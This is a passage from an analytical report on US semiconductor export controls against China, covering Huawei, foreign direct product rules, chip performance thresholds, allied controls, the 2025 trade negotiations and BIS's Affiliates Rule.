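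The listing also became part of the trade talks. Trump and Xi met in Osaka on 29 June 2019 and agreed to resume negotiations. Trump (2019) said that he would let American companies sell products to Huawei if the products did not affect national security, as the companies and Xi had requested. He added that China would buy large amounts of American farm produce. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that China wanted Huawei removed from the list altogether. Brookings counted the reduced pressure on Huawei and a pause in new tariffs among Beijing's gains from the meeting.

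Huawei stayed on the Entity List, however. The Commerce Department began to grant some licences in November 2019, but the Phase One trade agreement of January 2020 did not remove the company, and BIS tightened the controls in May 2020. The Osaka bargain was weaker for Beijing than the ZTE settlement because Washington could still refuse a licence for any sale, even if it had approved earlier ones.

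The extensions had a different effect on companies that used Huawei equipment. Telephone companies that expected another extension at each deadline got one five times, but not the sixth. A company that began replacing its equipment in May 2019 paid for it more than a year earlier than it had to, but did not have to rely on extensions that were sometimes announced only days before the deadline.

Congress learned from the ZTE case and set conditions on Huawei's removal from the Entity List before the administration had offered to remove the company, instead of trying to reverse a finished deal. The defence act passed in December 2019 barred the commerce secretary from removing Huawei until he had certified, among other things, that it had resolved the criminal charges against it. BIS could still grant licences, so a president could offer Beijing much of what removal would have given.

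### The foreign direct product test in three steps

The 2019 listing had a large gap. Huawei designed many of its own chips and had TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, make them. The chips were foreign-made and generally contained too little controlled US content to fall under the de minimis rule. TSMC could therefore go on supplying Huawei even though it used American machines. BIS closed this gap in 2020 with a foreign direct product rule for Huawei, and it used the same basic test in the later rules on AI chips and chipmaking tools:

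1. How did the manufacturer make the item? It must come directly from listed US technology or software, or from a plant with an essential machine that does.
2. Where is the item going, and who takes part in the sale? Each rule names certain destinations, certain parties or both.
3. Does the seller know, or have good reason to know, about that destination or party?

An item that meets all three conditions is subject to the EAR, though the sale may still not need a licence.

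The first Huawei rule, of May 2020, covered chips that Huawei or a listed affiliate had designed. It applied to a phone processor that TSMC made for Huawei because of the machines in TSMC's plant, because Huawei or its affiliate had designed the chip, and because TSMC knew who its customer was. But Huawei could still buy a similar chip designed by someone else. In August BIS therefore kept the condition on machines but extended the rule to chips designed by anyone, if Huawei was a party to the sale or the chip would go into something that Huawei made, bought or ordered. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September.

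BIS applied this rule to Huawei and its affiliates through a footnote to their names on the Entity List. This let BIS later write separate FDP rules, with their own footnotes, for other groups of companies.

### October 2022: from one company to a country

The rule of 7 October 2022 restricted advanced computing chips based on their capabilities, whether or not BIS had listed the Chinese buyer. BIS argued that such chips could help China modernise its armed forces, design weapons and carry out mass surveillance. The rule also controlled the machines for making the chips, since China could otherwise produce them itself, and restricted Americans' support for advanced chip production in China.

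Most of these chips come from plants outside the United States, so BIS wrote an FDP rule for advanced computing. For example, Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI accelerator, met the first of its three conditions because TSMC made the chip in Taiwan with American equipment. A sale to any company in China met the second. The third required the seller to know that the chip, or a computer containing it, was bound for China.

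A second new FDP rule covered foreign-made parts that were not advanced in themselves if the seller knew they were for a supercomputer in China. BIS also widened the rule for listed parties to cover a group of Chinese organisations involved in supercomputing, which it marked with a separate footnote.

The original rule required a licence only for chips that had enough computing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for China with the same computing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. Because this speed was below the threshold, Nvidia could sell the A800 in China without a licence.

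### October 2023: how BIS measures a chip

A year later BIS dropped the connection speed test and relied instead on total processing performance (TPP) and "performance density", which is TPP relative to the size of the chip.

TPP starts with the multiply-accumulate operation, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI models consist largely of such steps. The formula is:

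TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

The formula multiplies by 2 because each operation counts as both a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips usually work faster on shorter numbers, so the formula gives those operations less weight. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

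The A800 can perform 156 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992. On 8-bit numbers it performs 312 trillion, and 2 × 312 × 8 also gives 4,992. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only the parts made with modern transistors count towards that area. The A800 measures about 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04.

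A legal note on Mondaq about the 2023 rule sets out the thresholds:

| Level of control | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Higher | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The A800 meets both tests for the higher level. Sellers could still export lower-level chips to China under a licence exception if they notified BIS first, which gave officials a chance to object. BIS did not restrict chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

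The density threshold makes it harder to avoid the controls by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia halved the A800's design, each new chip would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800. But its area would also halve, so its density would still be 6.04 and the higher level of control would still apply. A quarter of the design would have a TPP of 1,248 and would escape control, but the buyer would need four chips to do the work of one and would lose time and power moving data between them.

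Manufacturers could still design chips to fit just under the new limits. Nvidia's H20, which it made for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule, has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold, and a density of about 2.9, too low for the tests that begin at a TPP of 1,600. Neither measure counts memory speed, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished AI model. The H20's memory was fast, so the chip was more useful for that work than one would expect from its TPP.

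### The headquarters test

The 2022 rule had another gap, because it depended mainly on where the chips were going. A Chinese cloud company could have a foreign subsidiary buy the chips and use them abroad. In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to more than 40 other countries, partly to stop intermediaries from sending chips on. For the rest of the world, it based the requirement on where the buyer or its parent company was headquartered.

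The test depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its head office, however many companies stand between them. For example, a seller needs a licence to supply a data centre in Ireland if its direct owner is in Singapore but its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The data centre's address and direct owner alone would not show that a licence is needed.

BIS did not have to list the Irish company, the Singaporean company or the parent. For advanced chips, it no longer had to name affiliates one by one, as it had been forced to do with more than a hundred Huawei affiliates. The FDP rule uses the same test in its second step, so it also covers a chip that goes from Taiwan to the data centre in Ireland without passing through the United States or China.

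The test is still only as reliable as the seller's information about its customers. A chain of holding companies can hide the parent company, and a business can move its head office while its managers and engineers stay where they are.

### December 2024: two rules for toolmaking

The controls on chips would matter less if China could make its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that Chinese companies had kept buying chipmaking tools from outside the United States, even though those tools depended on US technology or on parts made with it. On 2 December 2024, BIS issued two more FDP rules in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

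One rule covers a fairly short list of the most advanced tools when the seller knows they are going to China, another D:5 country or Macau. The other covers most other listed tools, but only if a company with a "Footnote 5" on the Entity List is a party to the transaction, or if the seller knows the item will go into equipment that such a company makes, buys or orders. BIS gave the footnote to nine newly listed companies and seven already on the list, according to Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology*. Manufacturers had asked for names because they often could not tell which Chinese plants made advanced chips.

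The main innovation was in the first step. Earlier foreign direct product (FDP) rules applied based on how the manufacturer had made the finished product. The new rules also cover a tool that contains a single chip made with American equipment, even if no American technology went into the rest of the tool. "Made" includes packaging and testing, so a chip from a plant without American machines still counts if another company tested it on an American machine.

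For example, a Singaporean company might build an etching machine in Singapore for a Footnote 5 plant in China, with an inexpensive Taiwanese chip in its control unit. If the Taiwanese plant used an American machine to make that chip, the whole etching machine meets the first condition. The buyer meets the second, and the manufacturer knows who placed the order. The manufacturer therefore needs a licence from Washington because of the chip, which may account for a tiny share of the etching machine's price.

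If the chip in the control unit came from the United States, the etching machine would instead be subject to the EAR under the zero de minimis threshold from the same package. A toolmaker usually cannot avoid the EAR by replacing an American chip with a Taiwanese one, because the FDP rule will cover the replacement.

BIS also told companies to presume that an American tool helped to make any chip in a listed machine, because such tools are so common in chip plants. The presence of a chip is therefore a "red flag", a warning sign that the seller must resolve before going ahead. A second law-firm note on Mondaq concluded that this affected "virtually every piece" of chipmaking equipment in the world, though it described the presumption more narrowly, as one that the chip itself is American. In either case, a foreign toolmaker would have to trace the origin of every chip in its machine to show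 that the rule did not apply, which few could do.

Other red flags dealt with companies that might stand in for a listed one. Sellers were supposed to be suspicious if a new customer had the same senior managers as a listed company or asked for a machine that the seller had designed for one, or if a plant that made older chips was physically connected to one that made advanced chips. These warnings partly made up for the absence of an ownership rule, but they relied on the seller to notice the connection, and a new company with unfamiliar managers would arouse less suspicion.

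The package also controlled high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that supply data to AI processors. South Korean companies make most of it. BIS applied the control to memory sold on its own, while memory packaged with a processor was generally subject to the rules for the processor.

China responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting graphite (Holland & Knight, 2024). Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these minerals. Beijing had asked for relief in negotiations over ZTE, but by the end of 2024 it was answering a US control with one of its own, which it could later offer to lift.

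### Exemptions for allies with controls of their own

The October 2022 rule immediately restricted American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, but ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan could still sell many advanced machines to Chinese plants. Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to join, because otherwise American companies would lose sales and China would still get equipment. Washington could ask both governments to write their own controls, or it could use FDP rules to impose American ones.

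The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan's new controls took effect that July and the first Dutch ones in September. In October BIS added more tools to its list, which the Mondaq note on the 2023 rule called an apparent attempt to match the Japanese and Dutch restrictions. At the same time it set a zero de minimis threshold for some older lithography machines that the Dutch had left out. Once the Netherlands extended its rules to those machines in September 2024, that threshold no longer applied, and ASML could apply to the Dutch government instead of BIS for a licence.

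That summer Bloomberg had reported that US officials were warning allies about a wider use of the FDP rule. The December package included this wider use, with two exemptions. A seller needs no licence under the rule for the most advanced tools if it ships from one of more than 30 named countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, or if it is in any other country that has adopted equivalent controls. Companies with a Chinese parent qualify for neither exemption.

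The Footnote 5 rule also generally exempts shipments from the named countries. South Korea was not among them, but it received a partial exemption. BIS required a licence for only one category of equipment exported from South Korea to Footnote 5 companies, and only if South Korea did not already control it. Companies from Singapore or Taiwan needed licences for a much longer list of equipment.

The exemption for equivalent controls is a clear exchange, in which a government that restricts its own toolmakers' sales frees them from BIS's restrictions. The list of named countries is weaker evidence of a bargain. BIS justified it by saying that these governments belonged to international export-control groups and had the legal power to control the tools. It did not say that each had used that power, and several of the countries make few such machines. Japan and the Netherlands also had their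 own security reasons to restrict sales to China. The order of events suggests that American pressure affected the timing and scope of their controls, but not that it was the only cause.

The approach avoided much of the trouble of 1982, when Washington penalised European companies for obeying their own governments. A Dutch toolmaker that follows Dutch export law does not face conflicting orders, and its government has no reason to use a blocking law. But Washington gives up some control, because the Dutch government can approve a sale that BIS would have refused, or allow engineers to repair machines that Chinese plants already own.

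The threat was persuasive because allied toolmakers could not easily remove every chip made with American equipment. A permanent rule would have been less useful, since enforcing it against ASML would have given the company and its customers a strong reason to look for other suppliers. The exemption also left a risk for Japan and the Netherlands, which had restricted profitable exports partly at Washington's request. If the United States later relaxed its own controls in a deal with China, their companies would have lost sales for much less benefit.

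## Chip controls enter the tariff talks, January to September 2025

When Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, he inherited the December package on chipmaking tools and a much broader rule on AI chips that BIS had published five days earlier. By September, while negotiating with Beijing over tariffs, his administration had stopped enforcing the broader rule, imposed two new controls on China, and then allowed most of the exports those controls restricted. Hardly any of this appears in the agreements that the two governments published. The evidence that Washington traded controls for concessions comes mainly from officials' public statements and, for some steps, only from unnamed sources in news reports.

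### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule exempted 18 allies, barred shipments of the chips to China and other adversaries, and capped how many about 120 other countries could buy. It also controlled model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training.

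BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Miller & Chevalier noted objections from American chip companies, members of Congress and allied governments outside the exempt group. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had told officials not to enforce it. A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule remained in the regulations, and BIS left the formal rescission for later. In the meantime, companies relied on Kessler's instruction to officials, and the December 2024 controls still applied.

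There is little sign that Washington rescinded this rule as a bargaining concession to Beijing. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Chinese companies already needed licences for these chips and gained only indirectly, because data centres in countries such as Malaysia could keep buying them without a cap.

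### A licence requirement for the H20

Nvidia's H20 fell just below the 2023 limits. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a licence to send the chip to China or any other D:5 country, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, the speed of its connections to other chips, or a combination of the two. The Commerce Department told Reuters that the requirement applied to AMD's MI308 (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*).

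The government's stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. On the same day, Trump signed an order raising tariffs on Chinese goods, but no published document connects the two decisions. National Public Radio reported that day, citing two unnamed sources, that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. Nvidia's notice shows that the government was telling the company it would restrict the chip, which is a reason for caution about other reports from unnamed sources that year.

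Nvidia at first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had agreed to buy, but it booked $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth (Nvidia, 2025). It expected to lose about $8.0 billion in sales the following quarter.

### The Geneva truce

By early May the United States was charging tariffs of up to 145 percent on Chinese goods. Negotiators met in Geneva and announced a truce on 12 May that cut the American rate to 30 percent and the Chinese rate to 10 percent, according to Fortune (2025). Each government cancelled its most recent increases and suspended another 24 percentage points for 90 days.

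The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025) committed the United States only to changing its tariffs, while China also agreed to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April, in addition to changing its own tariffs. The statement does not mention US export controls, so Washington had not agreed in writing to hold any back.

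The text of the truce does not mention rare earths, which are metals used in strong magnets and therefore in cars, missiles and many kinds of electronics. On 4 April China had begun to require licences for exports of seven of them. Washington expected supplies to resume under the truce. But the requirement applied to exports to every country, so Beijing could argue that it was not a measure against the United States.

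### Guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

The day after the truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) applied an existing ban on dealing in an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) while knowing that someone has broken, or is about to break, those regulations in connection with it.

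BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed the Ascend with American software and that a foundry had probably made it with machines that depend on American technology, so the foreign direct product rules covered it. Huawei therefore needed a licence to send its design files to the foundry, and the foundry needed another to send back the finished chips. Huawei's place on the Entity List could create a third licence requirement. Since the companies had probably obtained none of these licences, BIS presumed that the chips were the product of a violation. Anyone who later bought, used, financed or serviced one could also be liable.

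The presumption covered three models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but BIS warned that it could extend to any sufficiently powerful chip from a company headquartered in China. BIS told prospective users to ask the supplier whether the earlier steps had licences, and promised not to punish anyone who obtained a chip only to test its capabilities. The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* that the guidance amounted to a ban on these chips for both American and foreign users.

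In principle, a Chinese company could break US law by running a Chinese chip in a data centre in China. This went much further than the 1982 pipeline rules, which covered factories that licensed American designs or belonged to American companies.

In its first press release, BIS stated that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Beijing objected through the consultation channel set up at Geneva. By 16 May, when Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted an updated release, BIS had replaced the sentence with one about "the risks of using" such chips. Bloomberg's *China accuses US of undermining trade talks with warnings against Huawei chips* (2025) pointed out that the formal guidance had referred to risks from the start, so the revision softened the announcement without changing the legal exposure.

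On 19 May, China's Commerce Ministry likewise said that only the wording had changed, and that the guidance seriously violated the consensus reached in Geneva, according to *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The published Geneva text does not support that charge. Beijing may have understood the talks to include an unwritten promise of restraint, or it may have wanted to establish one afterwards. It kept its own commitments for the time being, and an Associated Press report in the Star Tribune described it going ahead with the removal of countermeasures even as it protested.

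Two days later the ministry warned that anyone who helped to enforce the guidance might be breaking China's anti-foreign sanctions law, as Wang (2025) reported in *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* traced this threat to Article 12 of the law, which forbids any organisation or individual to implement discriminatory foreign measures against China. A cloud company with customers in both countries could face a US penalty for using an Ascend chip and a Chinese penalty for refusing to use one, much as Dresser France had been caught between the US and French governments.

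### Design software and the London talks

Modern chips have billions of transistors, too many to lay out by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software. Most of it comes from Cadence, Synopsys and a division of the German company Siemens. On 23 May BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence to supply a broad range of this software if any party to the sale was in China or was a Chinese "military end user" anywhere. The requirement also covered re-exports. According to Cadence's filing, as quoted by the financial news site TipRanks, BIS cited an "unacceptable risk" of military use.

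BIS imposed the requirement by letter, without publishing a rule. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis called the approach novel in *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). A letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS can write or withdraw one in a day. Other companies and the public learn of it only if the recipient discloses it. Siemens also received its letter on 23 May. Synopsys received one on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts (Synopsys, 2025).

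By late May the Trump administration was complaining that rare earths were not arriving from China. The New York Times reported on 28 May, citing unnamed sources, that the administration had responded by halting some sales of chip software and jet-engine technology to China. On 30 May Trump accused China of having "totally violated" the Geneva agreement.

Negotiators met again in London on 9 and 10 June. Neither government published the terms, but officials on both sides described an exchange. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States had imposed some measures when rare earths were not arriving and would now lift them. On 27 June China's Commerce Ministry said that it would approve eligible applications to export controlled goods and that Washington would cancel a series of restrictions.

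On 2 July BIS withdrew the requirement with immediate effect, according to the Cadence filing that TipRanks quoted. Synopsys received a similar letter that day. On 3 July Tony Hemmelgarn (2025), the head of Siemens's software business, announced that the company had resumed sales to Chinese customers.

The software letters are the clearest case in this period of a control being traded away, because both governments described the exchange and BIS withdrew the letters within a week of the Chinese announcement. They are also consistent with an incentive to create a control in order to give it up. BIS had found an unacceptable military risk in May, but it dropped the requirement 40 days later without saying whether the risk remained. Officials may have believed the risk was real and still valued rare earths more. Either way, the exchange restored the US supply of rare earths that existed before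 April and China's access to software it had been buying before May.

### The return of the H20

Before the London talks, Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said Washington might ease controls on some chips but not on Nvidia's most advanced ones. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary and a lead negotiator, told Congress in June that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths.

On 14 July Nvidia announced that it was applying to resume H20 sales in China and that the US government had assured it of licences. The next day Lutnick told Reuters that the administration had put the chip into the trade deal "with the magnets". Bessent called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip" that Washington had used in Geneva and London.

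Bessent's July account is hard to reconcile with what he had said in June, and the Geneva statement does not support it. The restriction had also remained in force for two months after Geneva. Bessent may have been describing a private understanding, or presenting a decision made for other reasons as part of a successful negotiation. Lutnick's remark makes a link to rare earths more likely, but no document records what China gave in return for the H20 in particular. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025), which extended the tariff truce by 90 days in August, does not mention chips or US export controls.

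The government gave up less here than it had with the design software, because it kept the licence requirement and promised to approve applications. It could therefore halt exports again at any time. Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) dated the start of the government's review to late July, and the first licences followed in August.

### A 15 percent share of the revenue

On 10 August the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Trump confirmed it the next day, telling reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down. Fortune reported that Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China. Trump later asked for a larger share of sales of a more powerful chip, the H200.

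If Nvidia had recovered the $8.0 billion in quarterly sales it expected to lose, the government's 15 percent share would have been $1.2 billion. But in its report for the three months to 27 July, Nvidia wrote only that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent of the revenue. The government had published no regulation requiring the payment, and Nvidia had shipped nothing under the new licences. The company warned investors that a request for a share of revenue could expose it to lawsuits.

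One legal problem is the Export Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids Congress to tax "Articles exported from any State". The government may charge exporters for a service, but the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) because the charge depended on the value of the cargo, which had little to do with how much an exporter used the port. A 15 percent share of sales looks even less like payment for a service. The other is the Export Control Reform Act, which prohibits fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

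The administration could argue that Nvidia agreed to pay, and that a voluntary payment is neither a tax nor a fee. That argument is weak if Nvidia could not get a licence without agreeing. A better argument is that TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan, so a chip shipped from there to China is not exported from an American state and the Export Clause may not protect it. On this argument, BIS could still require a licence because its rules apply abroad, and the government could take a share without violating the Clause. The statutory ban on fees would still be an obstacle, since it covers any application under the EAR, wherever the chip is made.

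A court might never decide the question, because Nvidia and AMD, which had the clearest right to sue, also needed future licences from the department they would be suing.

### Arguments over selling older chips

Lutnick defended the sales by saying that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have to rewrite and retest much of it to move to Huawei's. Every H20 sold would also deny Huawei a sale and some of the money and experience it needs to improve. Huang had argued in May that the controls failed because they pushed Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar argument about other countries, where he expected Huawei to take over any market that American companies left.

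The argument is reasonable but limited, because dependence takes years to build and the US government had just cut off the H20 for three months. A Chinese cloud company that bought H20s in August had good reason to keep developing software for Huawei's chips as well, and Beijing encouraged it to. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and news organisations later reported that officials were discouraging purchases. If Chinese companies did not buy the chips, they would not become dependent on them, and the US government would receive no revenue.

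Critics also disputed the description of the H20 as an old chip. In late July a group of former officials and security specialists, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Lutnick to reverse the decision. They argued that the H20's fast memory suited it to running finished AI models, a large and growing part of AI work. They also thought the sales would add to China's computing power instead of replacing Chinese chips. Kessler's testimony to a House hearing in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 gave some support to that view, since buyers who could not get enough Ascends would buy H20s as well.

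John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected separately to the revenue share, warning that it would give the government an incentive to approve sales that strengthened Chinese AI. The 15 percent payment also did nothing to keep H20s out of military supercomputers, the danger the government had cited in April, so any serious risk would remain. If the risk was slight, the government had little reason to require a licence. Defenders can reply that most security decisions weigh a moderate risk against economic benefits, but BIS published no such assessment. Dutch or Japanese officials who had refused sales to China at Washington's request could fairly ask what payment would make those sales acceptable to Washington.

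The case for using chip controls as leverage depends on rare earths. A magnet shortage was threatening to stop American car factories within weeks, while the harm from letting China buy a few more AI chips was uncertain and years away. Easing chip controls in exchange for rare earths may have been the best choice available in June. The trade also showed Beijing that restricting rare earths could change US chip controls, which its minerals bans of December 2024 had not done.

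### Reports of a freeze on new controls

A decision to hold back a control is usually not visible, unlike a withdrawal, which at least the companies concerned can see. On 28 July, as negotiators met in Stockholm, the Financial Times reported that the administration had told BIS in recent months to avoid tough measures against China, so as not to damage the talks and the chance of a meeting between Trump and Xi. It cited unnamed current and former officials. No government document or public statement confirmed such an order.

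The public record is consistent with the reported freeze but does not prove it. BIS added more than 50 Chinese organisations to the Entity List in March and appears to have added no more until September. A freeze would explain the gap, but so would the staff departures and backlog of licence applications that Reuters described in August. BIS still issued the Ascend guidance and the software letters in May, so any restraint that month was far from complete. An instruction to hold back would make more sense after the London talks, when Washington had a deal to protect.

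Any freeze had ended by 12 September, when BIS listed 23 more Chinese organisations, two days before negotiators were due to meet in Madrid. On 13 September Beijing opened two investigations, one into alleged dumping of American analogue chips and one into whether US chip policy discriminated against China.

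## The Affiliates Rule of September 2025

On 29 September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on a listed party to any foreign company in which listed parties held 50 percent or more. The rule restricted thousands more companies without naming them, less than three weeks after BIS had listed 23 Chinese organisations by name. BIS put it into force the same day, before asking for comments, and suspended it six weeks later under a truce with China. BIS did not repeal the rule, so companies still have to know what it would require of them.

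Officials had discussed the idea for months. Mondaq's *New BIS 50% Rule Will Significantly Impact US Businesses Exporting Advanced Technology* reported that Landon Heid, the nominee to run export licensing at BIS, called it "a simple fix" at a Senate hearing in April, and that a BIS official confirmed in June that the bureau was preparing the rule. The rule's docket number begins with 250509, which looks like a date in May. If BIS had a draft by then, the reported freeze on new measures against China could explain the delay until late September, but so could the time BIS needed to consult four other departments, as it was required to do.

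### The "legally distinct" standard

Under the old standard, a listing covered whatever was legally part of the listed company. This included branches and operating divisions, even those under a different name, but not separately incorporated subsidiaries, parents or sister companies. BIS restated this standard in an update to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016) on 10 November 2025, when the suspension brought it back. Sellers could supply an unlisted affiliate, though BIS encouraged them to check that it was a separate company and would not pass the goods to the listed one. An affiliate that bought goods as a front for a listed company was probably breaking the law, as an unrelated company doing the same would be.

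The old standard also stopped at national borders for nearly all listed parties. If a listed Chinese company had a sales office in Malaysia, the listing did not cover the office unless BIS had listed it too or the seller had information that the goods were for the Chinese company. The Affiliates Rule removed this limit. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* noted that the change seemed to appear only in a table in the rule's introduction, not in the regulations themselves.

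The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two reasons for dropping the standard. A listed company could deceive suppliers by setting up a new company, and BIS then had to spend time finding the new company and writing another rule to list it. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* described this as a "whack-a-mole" problem. Kharon (2025), which sells sanctions research, quoted Matt Axelrod, a former head of export enforcement at BIS, as telling a webinar that it was frustrating how easily a listed company could set up an unlisted subsidiary.

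Huawei shows how little progress BIS could make by listing affiliates one at a time. Despite the 2019 listings, the company still had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries that were not on the list in summer 2025, according to The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business.

### The Treasury rule that BIS copied

BIS took its new standard from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US financial sanctions. OFAC keeps a list of "Specially Designated Nationals", people and organisations whom Americans may not deal with and whose property they must freeze. Under its 50 percent rule, OFAC treats a company as if it were on the list when listed persons together own half or more of it, directly or indirectly. BIS based its guidelines on a document that OFAC issued in August 2014.

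The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the Affiliates Rule would place a limited burden on business because exporters should already be checking ownership for OFAC. That argument is good for an American bank or a large American manufacturer, but weaker for many of the foreign companies that export controls reach. OFAC's rule mainly binds US persons and dealings that pass through the United States, whereas the EAR still apply to American goods after they leave the country. A distributor in Taiwan with no American staff may never have had to check a customer's ownership for OFAC, but the Affiliates Rule required it to check before reselling an American server.

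The two rules also have different purposes. OFAC's sanctions concern property, so ownership is a natural test. BIS was concerned that a subsidiary would pass goods on to its owner, and ownership is only an indirect sign of that risk. A subsidiary half owned by a listed company may have good reasons to keep its equipment, while an independent trading firm may be willing to divert goods for a fee.

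### Counting to 50 percent

The rule covered companies owned by parties on the Entity List or BIS's Military End-User List, or under certain OFAC sanctions programmes. It did not restrict companies in the United States, whoever owned them. BIS also left out parties under denial orders, because it already had a procedure for extending those orders to related companies. It left out parties on the Unverified List as well, which names buyers whose use of American goods BIS has been unable to check.

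BIS explained the calculation with an example. Companies A and B are on the Entity List. A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent. Their stakes add up to 50 percent, so the rule covers C. C owns 50 percent of Company D, so the rule also covers D.

A's economic stake in D is half of 35 percent, or 17.5 percent, and B's is half of 15 percent, or 7.5 percent, for a total of 25 percent. The rule still covers D because BIS treats C as a restricted company once its listed owners together hold at least 50 percent, and then counts C's whole stake in D. If D owned half of another company, the rule would cover that company too, although A and B would have a combined economic stake of only 12.5 percent in it.

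The same method can leave a much larger stake outside the rule. Suppose A owns 34 percent of C instead of 35. The listed owners now hold 49 percent, so C is not a restricted company. If BIS counts indirect ownership as OFAC does, C's own holdings do not count. C could then own all of D, giving A and B a 49 percent economic stake in D, and the rule would not cover D.

| Listed owners' stake in C | C's stake in D | Listed owners' economic stake in D | Does the rule cover D? |
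|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent | Yes |
| 49 percent | 100 percent | 49 percent | No |

A seller therefore has to start with the listed parties and work down the ownership chain, checking at each level whether listed and restricted owners together hold at least half of the company, instead of simply multiplying the percentages.

The rule does not automatically apply when a listed company controls another company without owning enough of it, for example by appointing most of its directors while holding only 30 percent of its shares. BIS treated a significant minority stake or overlapping boards only as a red flag, which does not in itself require a licence.

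### Inheriting the strictest owner's terms

Some Entity List entries require a licence for every item subject to the EAR, while others require one only for items on the Commerce Control List. BIS may review applications for one company under a presumption of denial and those for another case by case. Under the Affiliates Rule, a company with several restricted owners faced the strictest terms that applied to any of them.

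In BIS's example, sellers need a licence to send A anything subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. They need a licence to send B only items on the Commerce Control List, and BIS judges each application on its merits. A's terms apply to C. B's listing would not require an American company to get a licence to ship B an ordinary office printer, but the company would need one to ship the printer to C, which B partly owns. A's terms would still apply if B held 35 percent of C and A held 15. The rule set no minimum stake for the owner whose terms apply, so as worded it could apply A's terms to C even if A held only 1 percent, provided the listed owners together held at least 50 percent.

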